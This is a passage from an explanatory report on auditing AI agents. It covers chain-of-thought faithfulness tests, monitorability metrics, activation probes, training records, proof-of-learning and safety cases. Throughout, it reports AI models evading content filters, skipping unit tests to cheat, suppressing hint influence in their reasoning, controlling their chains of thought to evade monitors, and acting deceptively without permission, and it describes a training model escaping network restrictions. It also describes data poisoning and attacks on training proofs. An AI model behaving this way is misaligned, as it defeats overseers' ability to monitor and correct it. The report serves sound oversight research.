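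A company that uses a closed model could contractually require the provider to keep the weights and the details on Cankaya's list for as long as complaints can arise, and to run checks for an auditor on request. Keeping old GPUs may matter less, because programs can reproduce their arithmetic on ordinary processors. Cankaya's program does this, and *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) does it for the matrix multiplications that make up most of a model's computation.

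If a complaint arrives before the model is retired, the company can also rerun the disputed step many times and store the results. To prepare for later complaints, it could ask the provider to sign each response together with the model's version. The company could still check the signature after the model is retired, although it would prove only what the provider claimed at the time.

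## Finding out why the agent decided as it did

Rerunning a model can show how often it gets around a block, but it does not directly show why the agent did so in the disputed run. Writers on agent audits disagree about whether the record needs to contain reasons.

Nian and colleagues make policy-relevant actions the unit of audit and exclude "every latent model state". The 2026 Singapore Consensus's companion report on agents recommends that developers also log reasoning traces that cover how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions.

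Nian and colleagues considered making interpretability a sixth condition of auditability, but concluded that record fidelity largely captures it. That seems wrong for questions about motive, because a log can preserve every field needed to reconstruct an action without showing why the agent spelled out the account number.

But the Singapore recommendation is harder to follow than it looks. A rejected plan produces no tool call, so an auditor can find it only in text the model wrote. Software also can't log how much a document influenced a decision, so the auditor has to rely on the model's explanation or run an experiment.

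### Which questions need reasons

An auditor doesn't need to know the agent's reasons to determine whether the email had approval, who instructed the agent, or whether somebody edited the log. Auditors can mostly check compliance with structural policies the same way, since those policies apply regardless of motive.

Mondaq's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for lawyers, explains that criminal liability generally requires both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, and that criminal law has traditionally held the operator of a technology responsible. The relevant state of mind is therefore usually a person's, and the evidence for it is in messages and meeting notes. The agent's reasons matter more directly if a company's own rule refers to purpose, for example by forbidding agents to reword a message *in order to* pass a filter.

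Negligence concerns whether the company took reasonable care, so the reasoning traces of earlier runs may matter more than the trace of the disputed run. If dozens of the earlier traces contained plans to get around the filter and nobody at the company read them, this would count against the company even if the agent had an innocent reason in the disputed run.

The company needs to know the agent's reasons mainly to predict whether the problem will recur. If the agent spelled out the number because a template told it to, the company can fix the template. If the agent generally tries to get around blocks, it will probably try to get around the next filter too. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks transcripts are not enough to answer such questions about the Hugging Face attack. It says independent researchers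 would also need to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and interview staff.

O'Keefe and Winter argue more broadly in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that AI undermines accountability when people cannot monitor it. Their argument is strongest for questions of intent and recurrence.

### Chain of thought as evidence

Most leading models write a chain of thought, a text in which they work towards an answer or action. It can reveal things that actions alone do not. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought contained a plan to cheat in an evaluation by skipping the unit tests, which check whether a program works. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* concludes that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

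OpenAI has also said that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that the monitor was not running at the time. The claim is therefore the company's own estimate of what would have happened.

A chain of thought can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose that before the second draft the agent wrote, "The customer may read this out over the phone, so I'll put the number in words." This reason is sensible, but it is faithful only if the possibility of a phone call influenced the choice. If the agent would have kept the digits had the filter not blocked them, the explanation leaves out the factor that mattered. The sentence is the same in both cases, so the auditor can't tell them apart by reading it and has to change the suspected factor, here the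 block, to see whether the agent behaves differently.

### The planted hint

Researchers have turned this idea into a standard test.

1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. They ask the same question again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that an expert favours C.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
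4. They check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint's influence.

The faithfulness rate is the share of these cases with an acknowledgement:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{influenced cases that acknowledge the hint}}{\text{all influenced cases}}$$

In April 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known version of this test. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the hint, it acknowledged doing so in 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did in 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than the faithful ones, so a detailed explanation was not a sign of honesty. The researchers also trained models with rewards for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that the models often made up a justification for the wrong answer.

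These models are now old, and newer ones vary widely. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models with public weights 498 questions each, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, or about 29% of the hinted runs. In these cases, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied by kind of hint, and was only 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did.

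Young also searched for keywords that refer to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. He takes this to mean that models recognise the influence and systematically suppress it. That is a strong claim, since an answer is usually a short summary that leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a company that logs only the answers loses much of the evidence.

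The exact percentages are less reliable than the spread. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rate differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that exploit a model's tendency to agree with people, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance. Some answers might also have changed without any hint, because repeated runs differ even at temperature 0. A model that switched to C for that reason would count as unfaithful for not mentioning a hint it never used.

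Researchers also dispute what the test measures. A hint can shape the written steps even if the model doesn't mention it. Exame reports that in a July 2026 paper, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava applied other measures of faithfulness to explanations that fail the hint test. For some models, more than half of these explanations were faithful by those measures. Leaving out the hint is therefore weaker evidence that an explanation is false than the 2025 figures suggested.

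Young cites a result from logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. This may be the most worrying result for auditing an agent, because most of what influences a working agent is ordinary material, such as a template or a note from an earlier task, which looks more like a helpful hint than a harmful one.

### From faithfulness to monitorability

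A monitor doesn't need a complete account of the model's reasoning. It only needs enough to tell misbehaviour from normal work, and researchers call this weaker property monitorability. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's evaluations, measures it by multiplying two rates:

$$g^2 = \text{share of violations flagged} \times \text{share of harmless runs cleared}$$

A monitor that flags 80% of violations and clears 90% of harmless runs scores 0.72. One that flags every run scores 0, because it clears no harmless ones.

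A monitor can miss more violations when it also reads the agent's chain of thought. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra checked runs in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation doesn't include the number of runs or an explanation. The institute warns that models of the same family may share blind spots. It couldn't fully test whether this explains the result, because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to use only OpenAI's models on the full reasoning.

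A persuasive account could also have led the monitor to drop a correct suspicion. METR's investigators had noticed this weakness in the model they used for their own analysis. An auditor can guard against it by judging the actions before reading the reasons for them, judging them again afterwards, and recording both judgements.

### How training and design affect the evidence

Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, described the ability to read a model's reasoning as an opportunity that may be fragile, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. The decisions that matter most are whether to reward or penalise the reasoning text, whether to let graders see it, and how much of its reasoning the model should do in text.

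#### Rewarding or penalising the text

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the grader marks down an attempt because the chain of thought mentions a forbidden shortcut, the model can improve its score either by not taking the shortcut or by not mentioning it. Penalising bad thoughts can therefore remove the evidence of the behaviour without stopping it.

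Training can also push the other way. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward chains of thought that are informative about the model's own output. Their measure is mutual information, which for a task $X$, a chain of thought $C$ and an output $Y$ is

$$I(C;Y \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, C)$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the output. Suppose that an observer who knows only the task thinks the agent is equally likely to send an email or hold it back. That is one bit of uncertainty. If reading the chain of thought typically makes the observer 90% sure, about 0.47 bits remain, so the text supplied 0.53.

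This reward needs no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models after other training had made their reasoning harder to monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. But a text can predict an action without giving a reason for it. For example, "I will now write the number in words" would score very well but wouldn't tell an auditor why the model chose to write it that way.

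#### Letting graders see it

A developer can avoid the perverse incentive by removing the chain of thought before the grader sees an attempt, but this is easy to get wrong. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded the chain of thought of some models during reinforcement learning. After investigating, it concluded that the error was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused the reviewer. This is one expert's judgement, but it came from outside OpenAI.

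Hiding the text from graders is not enough either. When Chen and colleagues rewarded only the final answers, the models learned to exploit the hints and mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

#### Reasoning outside the text

A chain of thought can show only the reasoning that a model does in text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracks how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and how well it can alter its chain of thought on instruction, treating both as warning signs. Better base models and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI's researchers call both signs imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

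A looped language model passes each token through the same layers several times, rather than once as an ordinary model does. It can therefore do more computation before it writes the next word, and Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* explains that the resulting text is sparser and harder to interpret. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm at OpenAI's use of this design in GPT-6 Astra. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque.

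Cost is another reason to keep a model's written reasoning short. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power. A company that expects disputes could choose to pay for the extra computing power.

### Reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

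In March 2026, models' ability to control their own chains of thought looked like a minor concern. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described tests of whether models could follow instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that most models succeeded less than 10% of the time. In that study, reinforcement learning made open models much worse at the task, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's later finding that reinforcement learning can increase control. The effect probably depends on the kind of training.

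Six months later, the results had changed. According to OpenAI figures reported in Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9% when the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra in September, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and it could sometimes avoid detection when testers pushed it to. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from adversarial tests, in which testers instruct the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. OpenAI also saw no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text.

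The first qualification is only partly reassuring. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes Astra's system card, the technical document that accompanies the model, in which OpenAI reports that its standard evaluations also show a decrease. Still, being able to control the text is not evidence of an intention to deceive. Inc. Russia notes that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control were no better at evading monitors.

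For an auditor, the practical effect is that a clean chain of thought proves less than it used to. Let $p$ be the probability, before reading the text, that the agent evaded the filter deliberately, and let $r$ be the share of deliberate evasions that the text reveals. If innocent runs never look guilty, the probability of a deliberate evasion after reading a clean text is

$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)}$$

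A clean text lowers the probability of evasion from 50% to about 17% if texts reveal 80% of evasions, but only to about 38% if they reveal 40%. These rates are invented, and nobody has published measured ones for ordinary office work. An explicit plan to get around the filter is strong evidence of evasion at either rate, provided the log is authentic.

OpenAI itself concludes that auditors need techniques beyond examining the chain of thought.

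### Reading the model's activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes a text. Because they record the computation itself, an auditor may want to examine them when the agent's written account is in doubt. A common way to read them is to build a probe, which is a small classifier.

1. The auditor collects drafts in which the model reworded a message to pass a filter, and drafts in which it reworded one for other reasons.
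2. The auditor runs the model on these drafts and saves the activations from one layer.
3. The auditor trains the probe to tell the two groups apart and tests it on drafts it has not seen.
4. The auditor applies it to the step in dispute.

The company wouldn't need to store activations, which would take up 240 megabytes for a 400-token email in a model with 60 layers and 5,000 two-byte values per layer. An auditor with the weights can recompute the activations from the logged text, but only if the log contains everything the model read and wrote, including its chain of thought.

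Young cites earlier work suggesting that probes may detect information missing from a model's chain of thought. A 2026 result suggests that training can make probes more useful. When Bakker and Anwar applied their reward to models with no known reasoning defects, both probes and monitors that read the text became better at predicting unsafe responses.

Predicting responses across a test set is easier than explaining one decision. Suppose a probe detects 95% of evasions and wrongly flags 5% of other drafts. If one draft in 100 is an evasion, only about 16% of the flagged drafts are evasions. A probe also shows only that the information is present in the model, not that the model used it. To test whether it did, the auditor must alter the activations and see whether the model still spells out the number. The whole procedure also depends on somebody knowing the true reason for each example in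 step 1.

Interpretability methods are weakest on the cases that matter most here. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models, agentic behaviour and long chains of thought. He also searched METR's 91-page report on the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's 51-page report, and found no mention of activations or interpretability in either. He complains that the model "went unread", which is a fair description, though he accepts that the tools' limits were part of the reason. The investigators could not have tried these methods because they had no access to the model. OpenAI is now looking into activation monitoring, according to Financial Express.

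### Readable models or audits of behaviour

If explanations after the fact are this uncertain, a developer could instead build a system whose reasons are readable from the start. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into a small program, in Python or a logic language, and ordinary software runs it. The program is a faithful explanation of the answer, because running it produced the answer. In the email case, the program might return "block" because the field "account number" is on a list of restricted fields, and the auditor could point to the line that checks the list.

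This reduces the problem but also moves it, because a language model still writes the program, and its reasons for writing that program may be no clearer than its reasons for writing an email. Young also notes that the method does not extend to open-ended reasoning that nobody can translate into symbols. Much of the work companies want agents to do depends on reasoning of this kind.

An auditor can instead examine behaviour alone. Actions leave evidence outside the model, in the mail gateway or the database, which an auditor can check whatever the model's architecture. Auditors can also use behaviour to answer some questions about causes. If the model spells out the number in 30 of 100 reruns with a block and in none of 100 without one, the auditor can conclude that the block is very probably a cause, without relying on the model's explanation.

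Behavioural tests can't establish how the model will act in situations unlike those tested. One model may reword a message because it has learned a trick for this filter, and another because it tries to get past any obstacle. The two could behave identically in every rerun of the email task and differ the first time a payment system refuses a transfer. Readable reasons would be most valuable in such cases, but they are also hardest to obtain, because the difference may lie in general habits that the model never puts into words. Auditors who search a model for hidden faults face the same difficulty on a larger scale.

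On present evidence, behaviour is the better basis for judging a single run. Companies should still log the chain of thought where their provider allows it, because logging takes few resources and the log sometimes contains a plain admission. But an auditor should treat the chain of thought as the agent's own account and check it against other evidence. The case for readable design is strong for narrow decisions with serious consequences. For example, a company could let a language model draft its emails but have a short, readable program decide which fields of a customer's record the model receives. If the program withholds the account number, the model cannot disclose it, whether in digits or in words.

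## Keeping evidence of how the model was trained and changed

An auditor who reruns the model and finds that it often gets around blocks will want to know what caused this, because each cause needs a different repair. The log of the disputed email can't show the cause, since several faults in the model's development could have led to the same run. The training data may have included call-centre transcripts in which staff read account numbers aloud, so the model learned to write them as words. Training may have rewarded the agent for every email it delivered, so getting past a filter scored better than stopping. Or the provider may have modified the model a week before the complaint to make it give up less easily.

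The log also can't show whether an earlier audit covered the model that wrote the email, since a provider can change a model and keep its name.

### What a development record should hold

| Record | What to keep | What an auditor could learn in the email case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Source, licence, filtering and exact version of each dataset | Whether the model had seen account numbers written as words |
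| Training code | Code version, settings, seeds and hardware | Whether somebody else could repeat the training |
| Rewards | Grading code, instructions to grading models, and what the graders could see | Whether getting past a filter raised the score |
| Saved versions | The weights at regular intervals (checkpoints), with a hash of each | When the habit first appeared |
| Test results | All results, including those of abandoned versions | Whether the developer knew of the habit |
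| Approvals | Who approved each step, on what evidence and with what exceptions | Who accepted the risk |
| Agents' actions in training | Transcripts, tool calls and scores, and the version that acted | Whether training reinforced an actual evasion |

OpenAI accidentally graded chains of thought during training, an error nobody could have found in the log of a later run. The rewards entry therefore has to include what graders could see.

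Checkpoints help an auditor find when a fault appeared. Suppose a developer has 65 checkpoints, and the fault is absent from the earliest and present in the latest. The auditor can test the middle one, discard half the range and repeat. After six tests, the auditor will know which two consecutive checkpoints the fault appeared between. This works only if the fault appeared once and then stayed.

### A record from pretraining to monitoring

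*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a single hash-chained record covering a model's whole lifecycle. In one example, a bank adapts a provider's model to answer questions about mortgages. Months later, a customer complains that the assistant recommended an unsuitable product. The bank needs to know which version was running, what instructions it had and who approved it, but this information is often scattered across training tools, configuration files and emails.

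Under their proposal, the record would grow in five stages.

1. **Pretraining.** The provider records the source and licence of each part of the data, the filtering, the training settings and the test results. It also records who approved the start of large-scale training and any exceptions for particular sources.
2. **Selection.** The bank records which model and version it chose, the licence terms, the intended and excluded uses, and who is responsible.
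3. **Adaptation.** The bank records the data for further training (fine-tuning), any human feedback and any reward model built from it. Instructions, tool definitions and search indexes get version numbers too, because changing them can change the assistant's behaviour as much as new weights can.
4. **Deployment.** The record shows which version went live, where, for which customers and with which settings, and who can change or withdraw it.
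5. **Monitoring.** Staff add regular checks, complaints and incidents, with what they decided. Each update refers to a reason, a new evaluation and an approval.

Every entry has the same core fields, including the time, the person or program that acted, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. Human decisions have their own entries. These can be approvals, attestations (statements that something is true), or waivers (permission to deviate from the usual controls within stated limits). Suppose the bank releases version 3 under a waiver that lets it postpone one test until 30 June. If the record shows version 3 still running on 4 July without the test, a program can report a violation. It can also check that every release was approved beforehand.

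Ojewale and colleagues have written a small open-source library to show that keeping such records is feasible. With a few extra lines, a fine-tuning script records its start and end, settings, test results and checkpoints, and compliance staff can enter approvals without touching the code. The library is for companies that adapt an existing model and does not cover pretraining a new one. Ojewale and colleagues call the extra effort modest but report no measurements of time or storage and no trial in a company.

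Ojewale and colleagues also overstate what a hash chain can prove. They write that an auditor who recalculates the chain can confirm that nobody has truncated the record, but a chain alone does not reveal that its end is missing. Signatures and outside anchoring would help, but they are optional in the design and absent from the library. The library also doesn't record a training run unless someone attaches it to that run. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that the record shows the order of events but not their causes, so the bank would still have to interview staff.

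Much of the evidence belongs to the provider, which may refuse to share it. One proposal is for the provider to publish signed references, each containing an entry's identifier, a few harmless fields and hashes of the files concerned. If the bank later receives a document, it can check that it is the one the provider recorded. Until it receives the document, the bank knows that a data review exists but not what the reviewers found.

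### Proving that the recorded training produced the model

A developer could keep a record of training on clean data and release a model trained on other data. Researchers have proposed two kinds of proof that would show whether the recorded training produced the released model's weights.

Jia and colleagues introduced *proof-of-learning* in 2021, mainly so that a developer could show that it had trained a model and not stolen it.

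1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, the settings and a list of the data used at each step. It commits to them by handing over their hashes.
2. The verifier selects some of the intervals between checkpoints, loads the weights at the start of each, and repeats the training steps with the recorded data.
3. The verifier accepts an interval if the recomputed weights $\hat W_{i+1}$ are close enough to the saved ones:

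$$\lVert \hat W_{i+1} - W_{i+1} \rVert \le \delta$$

The tolerance $\delta$ is necessary because of rounding, which affects training as well as text generation.

The cost of verification depends on how much of the training the verifier repeats. If a training run cost $100 million and is divided into 1,000 intervals, repeating ten of them costs about $1 million. A checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model, including the running averages needed to resume training, might take 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes. A thousand checkpoints would take 14 petabytes, which is a lot, but a company that trains such models could afford to store them. An auditor who suspects a late change should check the last intervals, because checking ten random ones would almost certainly miss it.

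Security is a bigger problem than the resources the scheme needs. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues showed that somebody with only the finished model could invent earlier checkpoints and alter the data slightly so that each recomputed step landed near the next invented checkpoint. This took much less computation than honest training. In 2023, Fang and colleagues, who included several of the scheme's inventors, found attacks that needed even less computation and worked across more of the verifier's settings.

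One weakness that Fang and colleagues exploited is the tolerance, $\delta$. Suppose $\delta$ is 1 and a stolen model lies at a distance of 100 from random starting weights. The thief draws a straight line between the two, marks 200 false checkpoints 0.5 apart, and claims a learning rate so small that training barely moves the weights. A verifier who repeats any interval ends up about 0.5 from the next checkpoint, which is within the tolerance, and accepts it. The verifier could reject implausible learning rates, but would need to know which rates are plausible. Fang and colleagues conclude that a provably secure version needs a better understanding of how training works.

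*Proof-of-training-data*, which Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed in 2023, is closer to what an auditor of the email needs, because it concerns which data produced the weights. The developer commits to the training data and its order, the code and the checkpoints, and the protocol fixes the random seed so that the developer can't choose convenient starting weights. The verifier can rerun intervals of training as before, but also has a test that takes less compute. A model briefly memorizes the text it was just trained on, so its error on a batch should drop at the next checkpoint and partly rise again later. If the drop is missing, the developer probably didn't train on that batch at that point.

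Choi and colleagues report that their tests caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time. The tests are better at detecting declared data that the developer never used than at detecting small amounts of undeclared data, which can be harmful. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with up to 13 billion parameters. The verifier also needs access to the data and the weights, which developers guard closely.

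Neither kind of proof appears to have been tested publicly on a frontier model. Choi and colleagues worked with GPT-2 and the open Pythia models, the largest of which has 12 billion parameters. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh removed the need for a tolerance in 2024 by recording how the developer's GPU rounded, but their largest model had 117 million parameters. Cryptographic proofs of training, which could keep the data secret, are less developed. A system published in 2024 took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of an image model with 10 million parameters.

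Reinforcement learning is harder to verify than the training in these experiments, because an agent produces its own training data by acting. A verifier could repeat the weight updates from stored attempts and scores, but would have to rerun the agents and their environments to check that the attempts were genuine. For now, a developer can at least commit to its checkpoints and data as it trains, so that it cannot invent a different training history after a complaint.

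### Matching the audited model to the one in use

The auditor can compute a hash of the weights they tested and publish it with the findings. The software that serves the model can compute the hash of the weights it loads and write it to the log. If the two hashes match, the files are identical.

Comparing hashes can show that two sets of weights differ, but not by how much. Compressing audited weights from 16 bits to 4 changes the hash, as does retraining the model for a month. The development record should therefore describe each conversion precisely enough for the auditor to repeat it and get the same hash. The auditor should also retest the compressed version, because compression can change behaviour.

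An agent's behavior depends on more than its weights. In the email case, the agent's instructions, tools, filter and sampling settings must also match. OpenAI's agent in the Medicare case lacked the public models' usual safeguards, so auditors would have learned little about it from auditing a public model with its safeguards on.

A dishonest provider could also log the correct hash but load different weights. An auditor can check for this by comparing logged outputs with those of a trusted copy, as Karvonen and colleagues do, or ask for a processor that can produce proof of which program and weights it loaded. If the service divides requests among several models, the log needs to record which model handled each request.

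### When an audit finding lapses

An audit finding describes a system as it was on a certain date. Suppose that in May an auditor gives the writing agent 400 drafts that the filter blocks, and the agent evades the filter four times, or 1% of the time. The auditor specifies that if the weights, the instructions or the filter change, the finding lapses unless the agent evades the filter fewer than four times in 100 new tests.

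In June the provider releases an update that makes the model more persistent, and the agent evades the filter in nine of the 100 new tests. The May finding is still true of the old version, but the company can no longer cite it for the agent it uses. The short retest is a reasonable compromise when updates are frequent. It would have raised a false alarm about 2% of the time if the true rate had stayed at 1%, and would have missed the increase about 2% of the time if the rate had risen to 9%.

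The update does not void everything that the auditor found.

| Finding in May | What would make it lapse | After the June update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent evades the filter in about 1% of blocked drafts | New weights, instructions, sampling settings or filter | Lapsed |
| No grader saw the chain of thought in training | Any further training | Holds only for the training before May |
| The gateway logs every call to the mail tool | A change to the gateway or the agent's software | Still valid |
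| The employee sees the blocked draft before approving | A change to the approval screen | Still valid |

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had performed worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the AI commentator thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems says that the newer model was more deceptive about its own actions and more often went ahead without permission. Anyone who had used tests of GPT-6 Astra to judge its successor would have been wrong, even though newer versions are usually expected to be better.

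A finding can also lapse when the model stays the same but its use changes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. The conditions on a finding should therefore include the longest task and the widest permissions the auditor tested, as well as an expiry date in case of unforeseen changes.

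A measure of general capability could serve as another trigger. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants developers to show sufficient safeguards before their models pass agreed thresholds, which it would base partly on perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

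Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave the $i$-th token. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower perplexity.

Perplexity has weaknesses as an audit trigger. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that it is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. An agent could therefore become much more capable without triggering a new audit. OpenAI's published perplexity values also come from tests on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

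### Agents that act during training

In reinforcement learning, an agent runs programs and uses tools, so it may affect other people's computers before anyone has decided to release it. Older accounts of training describe only a model that reads text and has its weights adjusted.

On 20 September 2026, a research model that OpenAI was training got through a gap in the network restrictions, gained limited internet access and queried a public chatbot. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. An audit that began at release would have missed the incident.

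A training transcript is evidence of what an agent did, but it can also be used to train the next version. If an agent completes a task by breaking out of its test environment, a careless grader may reinforce the breakout by giving the attempt a high score. Each transcript should therefore include a record of the weights that produced it, the score it received, and the training update that used it. The developer can then check whether the model learned from a breach and, if it did, go back to an earlier checkpoint.

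A misaligned model's output can affect other models. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace every use of such output, for example as training data or for grading other models. If a misaligned model graded 50,000 of another model's answers and the record doesn't mark those grades, the developer can't remove their influence without discarding far more work.

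OpenAI also recommends write-once storage for transcripts, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This would protect transcripts from later edits, but investigators would still need the time of each action and the parts of runs that resets can erase. Both were missing in the Hugging Face case.

### Safety cases for training runs

Nine days after the incident, OpenAI published the proposal *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies it to development, including training and fine-tuning.

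Under OpenAI's proposal, a team would have to submit a structured safety argument before a frontier reinforcement learning run. The argument would explain how the team will train the model to behave as intended, contain it and monitor it. Several senior people, such as the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, could each veto the run. In their performance reviews, the leaders in charge would answer for the argument and for any incident. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alarm in time.

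In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI's internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the board may oversee them. The proposal does not cover the use of finished models, and OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

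A safety argument for training is harder to make than one for deployment, because the model does not exist yet. Developers can test containment beforehand, but they have to predict the model's behaviour from earlier versions and smaller runs. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale to validate its safeguards. An outsider should ask how closely the small runs resembled the large one, and at what point in the large run the predictions would stop being reliable.

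Other claims would be easier for an outsider to check.

| Claim | What an outsider could do | What would remain uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents in training cannot reach the internet | Inspect the network and try to get out with the help of a strong model | Routes that nobody tried |
| Graders do not see the chain of thought | Read the grading code and a random sample of what graders received | Inputs outside the sample |
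| Rewards do not favour breaking rules | Read the highest-scoring transcripts and score them again | Violations that the outsider also fails to recognise |
| An unanswered alarm pauses the run | Set off a test alarm and time the pause | Incidents that raise no alarm |

Apollo Research, one of four outside groups that OpenAI admitted in November, plans to examine whether training gave models an incentive to work against their developers. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will receive checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions in training. OpenAI also has its strongest models attack its containment already, and an outsider could begin with those results. The company's claim that it can stop research models' output within 35 seconds of an order is easy to test.

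An outsider can also check the reasoning that connects the claims. If containment fails against 1% of serious attempts and monitoring misses 10% of escapes, one attempt in 1,000 would succeed unnoticed. This assumes that a model that can escape is no better than others at avoiding the monitor, which seems doubtful because the same skills help with both.

A written argument would probably not have prevented the September incident by itself, because it would have included the claim that the network restrictions worked. But the incident would have refuted that specific claim, and OpenAI could have looked up which other runs depended on it.

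It is hardest to check whether the list of dangers is complete. thezvi criticises OpenAI's approach for relying on such lists and doubts that following the whole approach would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempt as a misalignment incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. The definition affects what an outsider would conclude from the incident count, because a run with 40 blocked escape attempts and no successful ones could be recorded as 40 incidents or none.

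## Giving auditors access to the model, and what they find with it

How much an outsider can learn about a model depends on what the developer lets them do with it. Customers can usually only send inputs and read outputs. An auditor may also need to look inside the model, retrain it or talk to the people who built it.

### Kinds of access

*Frontier AI Auditing* lists more than 30 sources of information that a developer could open to an auditor. The table groups the main ones.

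| Access | What the auditor can do | What it could show about the writing agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries only | Send inputs to the released model and read the outputs | How often it evades a filter in situations the auditor thinks of |
| A version without safeguards | Query the model with its refusals and filters removed | What it could do if the safeguards failed |
| Internal activity | Read and alter activations while the model runs | Whether it recognised a test |
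| Weights and fine-tuning | Retrain a copy, or compare checkpoints | Whether a poor test result hides an ability |
| Documents and logs | Read test results, training records, incident reports and minutes | Whether the developer knew of the fault |
| Staff | Interview people and sit in on meetings | Whether they follow the written procedures |

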